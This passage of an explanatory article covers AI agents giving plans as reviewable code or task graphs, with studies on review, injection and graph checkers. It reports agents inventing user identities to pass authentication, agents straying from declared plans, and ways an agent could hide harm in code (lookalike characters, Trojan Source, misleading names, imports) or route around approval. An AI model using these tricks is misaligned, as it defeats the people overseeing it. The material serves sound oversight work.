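# Programs and Executable Scripts as Reviewable Plans for AI Agents

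## What it means for an AI agent to hand over its plan as a program

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record or sending an email, and the rest of the software carries them out. Usually the model picks one action, reads the result and picks the next. Some agents instead write a series of actions in advance as a program. This program, called a *code plan*, shows what the agent intends to do, so a person or a piece of software can review it before a computer runs it as written. Programmers have long checked each other's code before running it, and the hope is that much of this practice will carry over to agents.

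Reviewers mostly look at a plan's *effects*, meaning anything the program does beyond computing a value, such as writing a file or charging a card. Effects can be hard to undo, as when a program refunds the wrong person or sends an email, whereas a wrong sum does no harm until something acts on it.

### One request in four forms

Suppose an online shop asks its agent to refund every customer charged twice in November 2026 and to email each a notice. The shop has written three functions for the agent to use as tools: `list_charges` returns card charges, `refund` refunds a charge, and `send_email` sends an email. The agent may not refund a charge above 200 euros or handle more than 500 duplicate charges in one run.

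In prose, the plan might read:

> I will look up all charges from November 2026 and find the customers we charged twice. I will refund the second charge if it is 200 euros or less, and email the customer. I will stop after 500.

Anyone can read this prose plan, but it leaves a lot unspecified. For example, two payments of 30 euros from one customer could be a mistake or two separate orders, and the plan doesn't specify which to assume.

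The agent could also state its actions as *tool calls*. A tool call is a request to run a named function with given arguments, and models usually write it in JSON, a plain-text format for names and values:

```json
{"name": "list_charges", "arguments": {"start": "2026-11-01", "end": "2026-11-30"}}
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"charge_id": "ch_1042", "amount": 39}}
{"name": "send_email", "arguments": {"to": "ana@example.com", "subject": "Your refund", "body": "..."}}
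```

A full run could take 1,001 of these calls: one listing, 500 refunds and 500 emails. Each call is exact and easy to compare with the limits. But the model can write only the first call at the outset, because it learns of charge `ch_1042` from the listing. The calls also don't show the 200-euro condition, so a reader who sees refunds of 39 and 112 euros has to guess that a rule produced them.

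A *task graph* draws the plan as steps joined by arrows, which show which step needs the result of which:

```
list_charges --> find_duplicates --> check_amount --> refund --> send_email


|                          ^


+----- email address ------+
```

The part from `check_amount` onwards repeats for each of up to 500 charges. A reader can now see the order of the steps at a glance, including that no email goes out before its refund, but still can't see what happens inside the `find_duplicates` box.

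Finally, the same plan as a short script in Python:

```python
charges = list_charges(start="2026-11-01", end="2026-11-30")

seen = set()
duplicates = []
for charge in charges:
    key = (charge.customer_id, charge.order_id, charge.amount)
    if key in seen:
        duplicates.append(charge)
    else:
        seen.add(key)

for charge in duplicates[:500]:
    if charge.amount <= 200:  # euros
        refund(charge_id=charge.id, amount=charge.amount)
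        send_email(
            to=charge.customer_email,
            subject="Refund for a duplicate charge",
            body=f"We charged you twice for order {charge.order_id} "
                 f"and have refunded {charge.amount} euros.",
        )
```

The first loop goes through the charges and sets one aside whenever the same customer has already paid the same amount for the same order. This condition defines "charged twice", and a reviewer can disagree with it. The second loop takes at most 500 of the charges set aside, skips any above 200 euros, refunds the rest and emails those customers.

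### Whole plans, and code written between observations

A reviewer can check an agent's whole plan only if the agent writes the whole program before running any of it. If the agent writes three lines, runs them, looks at the output and writes three more, the later lines don't exist yet when the reviewer could still refuse them. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, a check before execution can stop a plan before anything irreversible happens but needs the complete plan, while a check during execution can handle plans that grow as they run but covers only the next action or the next few. In the shop's case, a monitor could count refunds and block the 501st, but the first 500 would already have gone out, even if the definition of a duplicate was wrong.

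Writing the whole plan before acting also partly protects against *prompt injection*, which is text planted in data an agent reads to redirect it. For example, a customer might write in an order note that the assistant should refund all earlier orders too. In the usual step-by-step loop, often called ReAct (for reasoning and acting), the model reads the attacker's text right before choosing its next action. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) treats this as a flaw of the architecture, not of any particular model. If the model writes the script from the shop's request alone, before reading any customer data, the note becomes a value in a variable, and the interpreter never treats it as an instruction. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) calls this control-flow integrity, a term from software security. It protects which operations run and in what order,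 but not the values they use, so a forged email address in the charge records would still go straight into `send_email`.

According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), agents that settle on a program before acting have so far worked only in simple settings, with a few well-defined tools whose side effects are known beforehand. The shop's three functions fit that description, but a web browser does not, because one click might do almost anything. *ActionEngine* (2026) applies the approach to this harder case, with a web agent that maps an application's screens and then writes its whole plan as a Python program in one call to the model. When the program hits an error, a second component observes, reasons and acts until it has fixed the problem, and it may change the plan along the way. If it does, a review done before the error no longer covers the program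 that is running.

Agents also often need to see some of the data before they can write a script. The agents Ronacher (2026) describes in *What is Codemode* commonly probe five to ten items first, then write a script for the rest. This is sensible because `amount` might be in cents, and the test against 200 would then let through refunds of two euros at most. A reviewer can still read the whole script, but the model has now read ten customers' records before writing it, so the protection against injection is weaker.

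An interpreter runs only the steps in a script, but an agent may depart from a prose plan after someone has approved it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models, none of them among this year's strongest, write a plan and then work through the task step by step with the plan in view. On three benchmarks of household, web and software tasks, the models carried out their declared steps in order in only 12 to 45 percent of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a fourth, WebArena, they did so in 42 to 68 percent. They did worst with long plans, and on the web benchmark Mind2Web they followed the declared order in 4 to 11 percent of runs with plans of more than ten steps. Even these figures are lenient for a reviewer worried about undeclared actions, because the measure allowed extra actions between the declared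 ones.

### How current products let models write code

Several companies now let models call tools by writing code. With Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, Claude writes Python that runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment. When the code reaches a tool call, it pauses while the developer's application runs the tool and sends back the result, then continues. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* works much the same way with JavaScript. Its sandbox has no direct network access, so a program can reach outside systems only through the tools the developer has enabled. Cloudflare's *Code Mode*, which the company still labels experimental, gives the model one tool that runs code and presents every connected service as a set of functions. Cloudflare calls the result a "compact plan".

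The companies' published reasons are mostly speed, cost and accuracy. When a model calls tools one at a time, every result passes through the model, which takes time and uses tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. In Anthropic's example, checking the budgets of 20 employees takes either 20 round trips through the model or one script that returns only the names of those who overspent. On a benchmark with 75 project-management tools, Anthropic measured 38 percent fewer billed input tokens at unchanged accuracy. On τ²-bench, a customer-service test where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, code cost about 8 percent more. An earlier Anthropic post describes a case where loading tool descriptions only as needed cut 150,000 tokens to 2,000. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) quotes a financial-research company that kept its quality with 21 percent fewer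 input tokens. Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, the post that introduced Cloudflare's version, suggest that accuracy improves because models have seen far more real code than tool calls.

These documents also discuss security. Anthropic points out that personal data can pass between tools without entering the model's context, and Varda and Pai note that the script never holds the keys to the services it uses. These protections against leaks would work just as well if nobody ever read the script. Reviewability is a by-product, and how much of it a developer gets depends on details the companies chose for other reasons.

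Anthropic's interface returns the full code with the first paused tool call, so an application could check the whole refund script before it answers that call and before any of the shop's own tools has run. But the code waits only about four minutes for a result, after which the call fails and the model typically tries again. Four minutes is enough for an automatic check, but a human reviewer who is away from their desk might not respond in time.

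Cloudflare's system supports approval, but only of single calls. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, a developer can mark a function such as `refund` as needing approval. The run then stops at the first refund, and the application can show a person the function and its arguments. Once the person approves, the script restarts from the top, reuses the recorded results of earlier calls, makes the approved refund and continues to the next one. For the shop, this could mean 500 approvals, each showing a charge number and an amount. Unless the application also displays the source code, the person approves all 500 without seeing the rule that produced them.

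OpenAI goes further and advises developers to use direct tool calls by default for "writes or approval-sensitive actions", to keep a clear authorization boundary. Refunds are both, so the code would only find the duplicates, and the model would then request each refund separately. This default is reasonable when nobody reviews the program, but a shop that does review it would no longer see the loop, the limit and the refund together in one text.

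Some scripts also call language models while they run, and a reviewer cannot tell from the script how those models will answer. For example, one script that Ronacher shows has a classifier model judge the mood of up to 100 bug reports.

### Separating the roles

Reviewing a plan before execution assumes that whoever writes the plan does not also approve it. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, made this separation the core of his open agency model. He contrasts the model with a single AI agent that forms its plans internally, perhaps in a form nobody can interpret, and then acts on them. In an open agency, generative models propose many plans, other systems criticise and compare them, and still others carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps, with budgets and monitoring. The plans have to exist outside the model that proposes them because other systems need to act on them. Drexler adds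 in a footnote that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". In a later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, humans choose among the plans with advice from AI systems.

Drexler allows that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any of these roles. When the plan is code, the executor can be something much simpler, an interpreter with no aims. The role of judge needs more care. Dantas and colleagues warn that a model which produces unsafe plans can also justify them when asked to criticise its own work, so a second opinion from the same model is less reliable than it seems. A reply to *The Open Agency Model* objects more broadly that corporations and ant colonies also have many parts, yet their goals can be notoriously hard to change. Dividing the roles does not by itself make a system correctable, and the reply asks for an analysis of concrete architectures,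 of which script review could form one part.

### Safe, and what was asked

A reviewer can judge a code plan from its text, from a trial run, or from knowledge of the business. *Static analysis* means drawing conclusions about a program from its text, without running it. The refund script's second loop runs at most 500 times and each refund is at most 200 euros, so the script can pay out no more than 100,000 euros whatever the charges are, assuming `refund` pays back the amount it receives. *Dry execution* means running the plan in a sandbox with stand-ins for the real systems. A stand-in for `list_charges` might return one duplicate of 39 euros and one of 240, while a stand-in for `refund` only records what it would have paid. The log would then contain a single refund of 39 euros. This result is concrete and easy to understand, but it holds only for the data tested.

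A person who knows the shop may notice, when reading the script, that some customers pay for an order in two equal instalments and that the script would refund the second as a duplicate. The static bound would still hold, and the dry run would show the mistake only if the test data included instalments.

The instalment error breaks neither of the shop's limits, so a reviewer has to check separately whether a plan is safe and whether it does what was asked. Even a script that does nothing satisfies every limit. The shop asked for a refund to *every* customer charged twice, but the refund script sends those owed 240 euros neither money nor an email, and it doesn't report whom it left out. Dantas and colleagues combine the two questions in the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly with a plan that also satisfies the safety rule. In one study they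 review, of agents handling customer transactions, a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents invented user identities to get past authentication checks, and when one unsafe route closed they found another.

"Safe" also only means safe by a stated rule, and the rule can be wrong. Suppose the shop wanted no customer to receive more than 200 euros without a person's approval, but somebody wrote the rule as a limit on each refund. A script could then refund a customer three duplicate charges of 150 euros, 450 euros in total, without approval, and even a flawless checker would pass it.

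## Deciding whether to ask for code or prose

The main argument for asking an agent for code is that code has one meaning. The interpreter determines what each line of the refund script does, so two reviewers who disagree about a line can find out who is right. Code must also specify the order of the steps and the exact conditions, which prose can leave vague.

With a code plan, the computer also runs the same text that the reviewer read. With a prose plan, people struggle to tell even afterwards whether the agent followed it. When Oota and colleagues had two people judge this for 100 runs on household tasks, agreement was low, with a kappa between 0.19 and 0.42 across the three models (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12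 of them at one company. Several still judged an agent's finished work largely by its plan, assuming that the agent had followed it. That assumption often fails for prose plans, but it holds for a code plan that runs as written, at least for the steps the text shows.

One drawback of code is that the people who have to approve it may not be able to read it. A shop's head of customer service may know who should get a refund but not know Python. Code also leaves out purpose. The refund script contains the number 200 but no reason for it. Even the intent is hard to see, because a reader has to get past sets, keys and string formatting to find the few lines that decide who gets money. Programmers can struggle with code too. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that changing a font size had taken quite a bit of time because an agent, rather than the developer, had written the code.

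### Whether models do worse when they write code

A readable plan might not be worth having if models made more mistakes in code than in other formats. The claim that they make fewer goes back to Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* introduced CodeAct, in which a model acts by writing Python. They tested each of 17 models with Python, JSON and fixed-format text on 82 tasks, most of which needed several tools. Python had the highest success rate, alone or tied, for 12 of the 17. The best model of the time, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, solved 74 percent of the tasks with Python, 54 percent with text and 52 percent with JSON. Python's advantage comes partly from loops and variables, which let one piece of code replace many separate actions. On tasks that needed only a single call, Python was the best format for just 8 of the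 17 models.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared Python scripts with JSON calls in 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. The comparison used 309 entries from BFCL v4, a benchmark that tests whether models call the right functions with the right arguments. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with scripts as with JSON calls. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra gained the most, 10.6 percentage points each, but several other gains were smaller than the margin of error.

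The remaining three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, did 20 to 27 points worse with scripts. When a script needed more than one line, they wrote a backslash and the letter n instead of a line break, which made the script invalid Python. Because of these failures, the average over all 14 models is slightly lower for code, at 77.0 percent against 78.6. Without the three models, code leads by about 82 percent to 78. Patel and colleagues attribute the problem to older models, but GPT-5.4-mini dates from March 2026, and GPT-5-nano, released seven months earlier, doesn't have it, so a team should test the model it uses.

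The tools in this comparison were stubs that only returned their own arguments. The scores therefore measure whether a model fills in calls correctly, but not whether its plan works when one step depends on the result of another. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. Its script called the circumference tool, then worked out the number itself and passed that on. A model can work out a circumference without the tool's result, but it can't work out what `list_charges` will return.

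Code's advantage is clearer when a plan needs many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 could issue 70 independent JSON calls at once without leaving any out, but it failed every test with 100, while its scripts covered all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 in JSON as well. A run with 500 refunds is far larger than anything tested here, but the same loop can handle five refunds or 500.

Both studies compared code with other formats for tool calls, and neither had models write plans in prose. The CodeAct agents also wrote their code over as many as ten turns, seeing results in between. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that most current models lose little or nothing by writing code instead of JSON. It is still unclear whether a model thinks a plan through better in Python than in English.

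### How well programmers judge code they did not write

Many people who use generated code don't read it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 53 percent of the scientists described checking such code by running it, and 19 percent by reading it. Running a script is a sensible way to check a data analysis, but a script that charges cards or sends email should run in a sandbox first.

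People who do read the code often miss mistakes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a description and an assertion (a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result), and asked them whether the assertion was correct. The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 either way, and more experienced programmers did no better.

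The gap was largest for a function that returns the elements two lists share, each once. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92 percent accepted it, but only 10 percent of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it fails whenever the first list contains a shared element twice. A script for finding duplicate charges might contain a similar mistake.

Kaufman and Murali also tested whether explanations help, by adding English comments to most of the assertions. The comments brought no overall improvement, even when they were exactly right. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. This is a reason to be wary of letting an agent summarise its own script, since a summary leaves out details.

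The functions in this experiment were small and had no effects on the outside world. Half of the assertions were wrong, which is probably a higher share than a reviewer would see from a good agent. Every participant could also see the code, so the results cannot show how well people judge prose alone.

Reviewers who can run the code and question the agent still miss many defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

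In 65 of the 71 cases, they checked something themselves, but many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Finding a defect also took time. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes, including prompting and repairs, on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Each task involved a single function, and even the shorter average exceeds the four minutes that Anthropic's sandbox allows.

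Dissanayake and colleagues chose the defects, and participants fixed between 8 and 75 percent of them, depending on the task, so different tasks could have produced a very different total. Participants were also finishing code, not deciding whether to let a plan run.

People may also understand code less well when an agent writes it than when they write it themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their files, and others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users produced more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code, especially if they accepted edits automatically. The questions came after the work and tested memory and understanding, not the ability to spot a bad plan. Still, a person reviewing an agent's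 script starts in a similar position to the agent's users, or a worse one.

### How well other people judge prose

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested whether prose is a safe alternative to code for people who don't program. A model wrote and ran code to analyse sales data, and 10 marketing and sales professionals saw only a prose account of its methods and results. Virk and Liu checked each account against the code and corrected it where necessary. They also warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to those who found them best.

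Participants still missed serious flaws, including some that they could have spotted without technical knowledge. One task was to estimate how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between 800 and 1,200 dollars. The analysis had tried only 1,000 dollars, and five of the ten participants did not notice. In general, participants found wrong statements more easily than missing steps. For the same reason, a shop could fail to notice that the refund script leaves out some customers.

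In a second survey, 18 new participants saw the accounts broken into numbered steps. Eight of the nine who saw the pricing task in this form noticed the flaw. When the steps also came with alternative methods, only four of nine did. On the other tasks, numbered steps made little difference.

The groups were small, and the tasks were analyses rather than actions such as refunds. More importantly, nobody saw the code, so the surveys cannot show whether prose worked better or worse than code would have. They do show that a faithful explanation in place of the code is not enough to make a business user a reliable reviewer.

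### What happens when people see both

No published study seems to have compared the problems reviewers catch in code and prose versions of the same agent plan, though two experiments come fairly close.

The first study, *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 students who had taken one programming course. They predicted what a function would return, first from an English description and then from generated code. They got all three predictions in a task right 59 percent of the time with the description and 33 percent of the time with the code. The comparison is not quite fair to code, because half of the functions contained deliberate bugs and did not do what the description said. At least once, 29 of the 32 students gave the description's answer for code that returned something else, apparently because they assumed the code did what it was meant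 to do. More than half also met Python features they didn't know, such as the square-bracket notation for taking part of a list, which the refund script's limit of 500 depends on.

The second experiment used logical formulas instead of scripts. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people rules for a robot team in a game of capture the flag. Participants had to say whether a plan that obeyed the rules would always win, might lose, or could not exist. They saw the rules as formulas, as indented English or as decision trees. On average they were right 45 percent of the time, and the format made no significant difference. As in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, people were better at accepting good rules than at rejecting bad ones. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such formulas interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

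A formula about what must hold at every moment of a game is harder to follow than a short script, so the 45 percent figure may not apply to code plans. But the result suggests that translating a plan into English does not by itself make people understand it.

### Code that misleads its readers

The mistakes discussed so far are unintentional, but an agent influenced by an attacker, or with aims of its own, could also write harmful code that looks harmless.

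Names and comments are the simplest means, because their wording doesn't affect how the code runs. A function called `within_limit` might not check any limit, and the comment "euros" in the refund script doesn't ensure that the amounts are in euros.

A second method uses characters that look alike. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in most fonts, but Python treats names spelled with them as different. Suppose a script has the line `duplicates = charges` near the top, with a Cyrillic "а" in `duplicates`, and then the usual `duplicates = []` with a Latin one. A reader would think the second line replaces the first. If the refund loop uses the Cyrillic spelling, it refunds ordinary charges as well.

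*Trojan Source* (Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, 2021) describes a subtler version. Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, includes invisible characters that switch between left-to-right and right-to-left text. By placing them inside comments and strings, an attacker can make an editor display code in a different order from the one the computer reads. A condition that looks like part of the program may actually be inside a comment. A checker can easily block both tricks by refusing any script that contains characters outside ASCII, the basic English character set, since the refund script needs no others.

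Imported libraries are a bigger problem. Python runs a library's code as soon as a script imports it, and that code can replace other functions, including `refund`. A reviewer who reads only the script sees an *opaque call*, one whose behaviour depends on code or data elsewhere. A checker can reject every import that isn't on an approved list, but someone must first review the libraries on that list.

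Skilled authors don't need any of these tricks. The Underhanded C Contest, which the computer scientist Scott Craver started in 2005, invited programmers to write C code that looks innocent but secretly does something malicious. The 2008 task was to write a program that blacks out part of an image but lets someone recover the hidden content. John Meacham won with a short program for an image format that stores each pixel's brightness as ordinary digits. His program replaces every digit with a zero, so 7 becomes 0 and 212 becomes 000. Both display as black, but the number of zeros still shows roughly how bright the pixel was. Every line does what it appears to do, so a reader has to think about the file format to see the leak. Even experts paid to audit smart contracts, which are programs that move money on a blockchain, overlook serious flaws.

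### Generating the prose from the code

A reader who needs prose doesn't have to rely on the agent to write it. An ordinary program can translate a script by rule, with one sentence pattern for each construct of the language and one for each permitted tool. For the refund loop it might produce:

> For each of the first 500 items in "duplicates": if the amount is 200 or less, refund that amount on the charge, then email the customer.

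Unlike a model's summary, this translation cannot drop the 200 limit or describe a step that isn't in the script. But it keeps any misleading names from the script, and a bad pattern can introduce new errors. If the pattern for `refund` adds the word "euros" and the amounts are in cents, the prose is wrong every time. A translation of a long script is also long. Siu and colleagues' experiment used this kind of literal English, and people did no better with it than with the formulas.

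A model can write a more fluent translation. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system in which a model translates a formula back into English, with instructions not to add or drop conditions, and a model then scores how well the result matches the original request. This could catch a plan that doesn't do what the shop asked for. But the model could still drop a condition despite its instructions, so this is a weaker safeguard than a translator that can't drop one. *NaturalEdit* (2025), a tool that links an adjustable prose view to the code it describes, raised programmers' median rating of their own understanding from 4.5 to 6.5. Such ratings are weak evidence, given how confident people were while missing defects.

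Neither kind of translation supplies the purpose, though some added words do seem to help with that. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy, 2025) reports an experiment with 56 participants in which labels that named the algorithm in a piece of code and gave some information about it raised comprehension scores by about 23 percent. A shop's own staff could name and describe the steps that recur in its scripts, such as finding duplicate charges, and attach each description only to code they have checked.

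### Choosing by reader and stakes

A single refund needs no script, because almost anyone can understand one tool call that shows the amount and recipient. Once a plan has loops or conditions, the agent should write it as code regardless of who will read it, because only code can run exactly as approved. The remaining choice is what to show the person who approves it.

A programmer reviewing a plan should see the code, and it should be short. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), participants found small programs easier to understand and mostly ignored the written summaries that came with larger edits. If mistakes are easy to undo, as with a script that only drafts emails, one careful reading of the code is enough.

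A reading that misses half the errors is not good enough if money or messages will leave the company. The reviewer should then write down the limits before opening the script, find the line that enforces each one, and test a case just beyond it in a sandbox, such as a charge of 201 euros when the limit is 200. In Kaufman and Murali's think-aloud study, ten programmers did best on assertions they could compare with the description clause by clause. A list of limits lets a reviewer compare a plan in the same way.

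A reader who doesn't program should see prose generated from the code, placed below the original request, and results from a trial run showing who would get a refund, how much, and which customers with duplicate charges would get nothing. Some of Virk and Liu's participants asked for this kind of concrete data, and listing the customers left out makes omissions visible. When the stakes are low, this reader can approve the plan without anyone else's approval. When the stakes are high, their approval should cover only whether the plan is what the shop wants, and a programmer and an automatic checker should approve the code. The agent can also provide its own summary, but nobody should approve a plan based on that summary alone.

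## Laying out the work as a dependency graph

A reader of a script has to follow variables from line to line to see which steps depend on others. A task graph shows these dependencies directly and leaves out most other details, so even a simple program can check its structure.

Computer scientists call the steps *nodes* and the arrows *edges*. Planners for agents usually write a *directed acyclic graph*, or DAG. "Directed" means every edge points one way, and "acyclic" means following the edges never leads back to the same node. A DAG therefore always has an order in which each step runs after the steps it depends on, and two steps with no path between them can run at the same time.

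### How a planner writes a graph

The usual design goes back to LLMCompiler, a 2023 system that Kim, Moon and colleagues (2024) describe in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*. Suppose a user asks how much Microsoft's market value must grow to exceed Apple's. A model, called the planner, lists three tasks: search for Microsoft's value, search for Apple's value, and do the calculation. The planner doesn't have the two values yet, so it writes `$1` and `$2` in the calculation as placeholders for the results of tasks 1 and 2. An ordinary program then runs both searches at once, replaces the placeholders with the results and starts the calculation.

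Kim and colleagues built LLMCompiler mainly for speed. It ran up to 3.7 times faster than a ReAct loop and cost up to 6.7 times less. An optional feature starts tasks while the planner is still writing the rest of the plan, so some tasks can run before a reviewer has seen the whole plan. This feature made runs at most 1.3 times faster, so a team that reviews plans loses little by switching it off.

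Lu, Liu and Dong (2025), in *OrchDAG*, use a format in which each task has four fields: an identifier, a tool name, a payload with the arguments, and a list of the tasks it depends on. In this format, the refund plan might look like this:

```json
[
  {"task_id": "task_1", "toolname": "list_charges",
   "payload": {"start": "2026-11-01", "end": "2026-11-30"},
   "dependencies": []},
  {"task_id": "task_2", "toolname": "find_duplicates",
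   "payload": {"charges": "$1.charges"},
   "dependencies": ["task_1"]},
  {"task_id": "task_3", "toolname": "check_amount",
   "payload": {"charges": "$2.duplicates", "max_amount": 200, "max_count": 500},
   "dependencies": ["task_2"]},
  {"task_id": "task_4", "toolname": "refund_all",
   "payload": {"charges": "$3.within_limits"},
   "dependencies": ["task_3"]},
  {"task_id": "task_5", "toolname": "email_all",
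   "payload": {"charges": "$3.within_limits"},
   "dependencies": ["task_3", "task_4"]}
]
```

The placeholder `$2.duplicates` stands for the `duplicates` field in the output of task 2. The shop's original tools handle one charge at a time, and a DAG cannot loop, so the shop has to write new tools that each process a whole list.

Models in 2025 had difficulty writing such graphs correctly. When Lu and colleagues tested several of them, GPT-4o did best, with 24 percent of its graphs entirely correct. The test was deliberately difficult. It included irrelevant tools, the output fields often had different names from the inputs they supplied, and a single wrong argument made the whole graph count as wrong.

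### Checking the structure

The first check is whether every step will get its inputs. For each graph in their dataset, Lu and colleagues check automatically that every task uses an existing tool with the right argument names, and that every placeholder refers to a field the earlier tool returns. If the planner had written `$2.duplicate` without the final "s", this check would reject the plan before anything ran.

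A checker should also look for cycles. If the refund waited for the email and the email waited for the refund, neither could start. To detect a cycle, the checker repeatedly removes a step that waits for nothing, along with its outgoing edges. If steps remain and each one waits for another, the graph contains a cycle.

Some agent toolkits allow cycles so that an agent can retry a step. Their graphs show which step may come next, not which results a step needs. A checker can follow the edges forward from the start to find steps that can never run, and backward from the end to find steps from which the agent can never finish. It can also find dead ends, which are steps other than the last that have no next step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts incoming email and drafts replies. A developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority messages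 but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Urgent messages still get replies, so a test that uses only urgent messages would miss the mistake.

### Checking that nothing bypasses approval

The most useful check for a plan that moves money is whether every route to a dangerous step passes through an approval step. Suppose the shop now requires a person to approve the list of refunds before any money goes out, and the planner draws this workflow:

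```
list_charges --> find_duplicates --> check_amount --> approve --> refund_all --> email_all

|                           ^

+-- all 50 euros or less ---+
```

The planner has added a shortcut for lists on which no refund exceeds 50 euros. With 500 refunds, the shortcut could pay out 25,000 euros without anyone's approval, even though it may look reasonable.

To find the shortcut, the checker deletes `approve` and its edges, then follows the remaining edges from `list_charges`. It reaches `find_duplicates`, `check_amount` and then `refund_all`, so the plan fails. The reviewer can use this route to locate the problem. If the planner removes the shortcut, the same search stops at `check_amount` and the plan passes. The checker visits each node and edge at most once, so the search is fast even on large graphs.

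The result depends on what an edge means. In the drawing above, either edge into `refund_all` is enough to start it. In an LLMCompiler graph, a step waits for all its inputs, so the same two edges would make `refund_all` wait for `approve` as well. The check would then raise a false alarm. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, calls these "any of" and "all of" joins. The checker has to interpret joins the same way as the program that runs the plan. If it assumes "all of" and the program uses "any of", it will miss the shortcut.

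Even when nothing bypasses the approver, the answer might have no effect. A step called `approve` finishes when the person answers, yes or no. If `refund_all` takes its list from `check_amount`, it could refund charges the person rejected. Instead, `approve` should return only the approved charges, and `refund_all` should take its list from there. The person then approves one list instead of up to 500 separate calls.

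### How well graph checkers work

Xavier and colleagues' checker, Agentproof, automatically extracts graphs from workflows written with the agent toolkits LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK. It runs six checks, including ones for dead ends and unreachable endings, and shows a route that fails the check where it can. Xavier and colleagues tested it on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects, including a group of brainstorming agents that passed the turn around forever. Ten had no human step, though some of these were for low-risk tasks that arguably didn't need one. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

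Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 workflows and deliberately included typical mistakes, so the counts show that the tool finds the defects it checks for, not how common they are in practice. The figure for missing human steps comes from a weaker check, which only tests whether there is a human step anywhere in the graph. The stronger check described above, which searches for routes around approval, is optional.

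In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof recognises a human step by the word "human" in the step's name, which is a weakness when an agent writes the graph. It would treat a human step named `approve` as a model step and raise a false alarm, and a planner could pass the check by naming a model step `human_review`. The shop should keep a list of the tools that count as approval somewhere the planner can't change it.

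The rules themselves also need review. Agentproof can check rules about the order of steps. One of the sample rules, "Deploy approval", requires an approval at some point after a deployment, so a workflow that deploys first and gets approval afterwards satisfies it.

Few developers get such checks by default. In *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks*, Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli (2026) compared ten agent platforms. Six checked before deployment that connected steps had compatible inputs and outputs, and only two of those also checked how agents were linked together. The other four checked nothing. Flandre and colleagues propose twelve rules. One requires strong actions, such as banning a user, to pass through a single decision point. Another requires an action to target the right person, so that a complaint doesn't get the person who made it banned. Their checker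 found every violation in 48 test workflows and 168 rearranged versions, but they had planted the violations themselves.

Another difficulty is that agent configurations can be incomplete. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small formal language for describing agents and uses it to build a linter, a program that flags likely mistakes. Because the language has precise rules, Liu could prove, for example, that a loop limited to 20 rounds stops after at most 20, as long as every call inside it returns. The linter found 94 percent of 835 agent configurations from GitHub incomplete. Many gave no instructions for the model or no way for the agent to finish.

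Most of these agents probably weren't broken. Liu checked 50 of the reported errors by hand and found that 23 were false alarms, usually because the missing information was in Python code elsewhere. When the linter read the Python code too, the share of correct reports in this sample rose from 54 to 96 percent. Similarly, 300 configurations showed no way to stop only because their toolkit handled stopping, while 88 had a real risk of running forever. These files describe standing agents, not plans for a single task, but a plan can have the same problem, since checking its graph is of little use if the program that runs it also takes instructions from somewhere else.

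### Checking that the steps fit together

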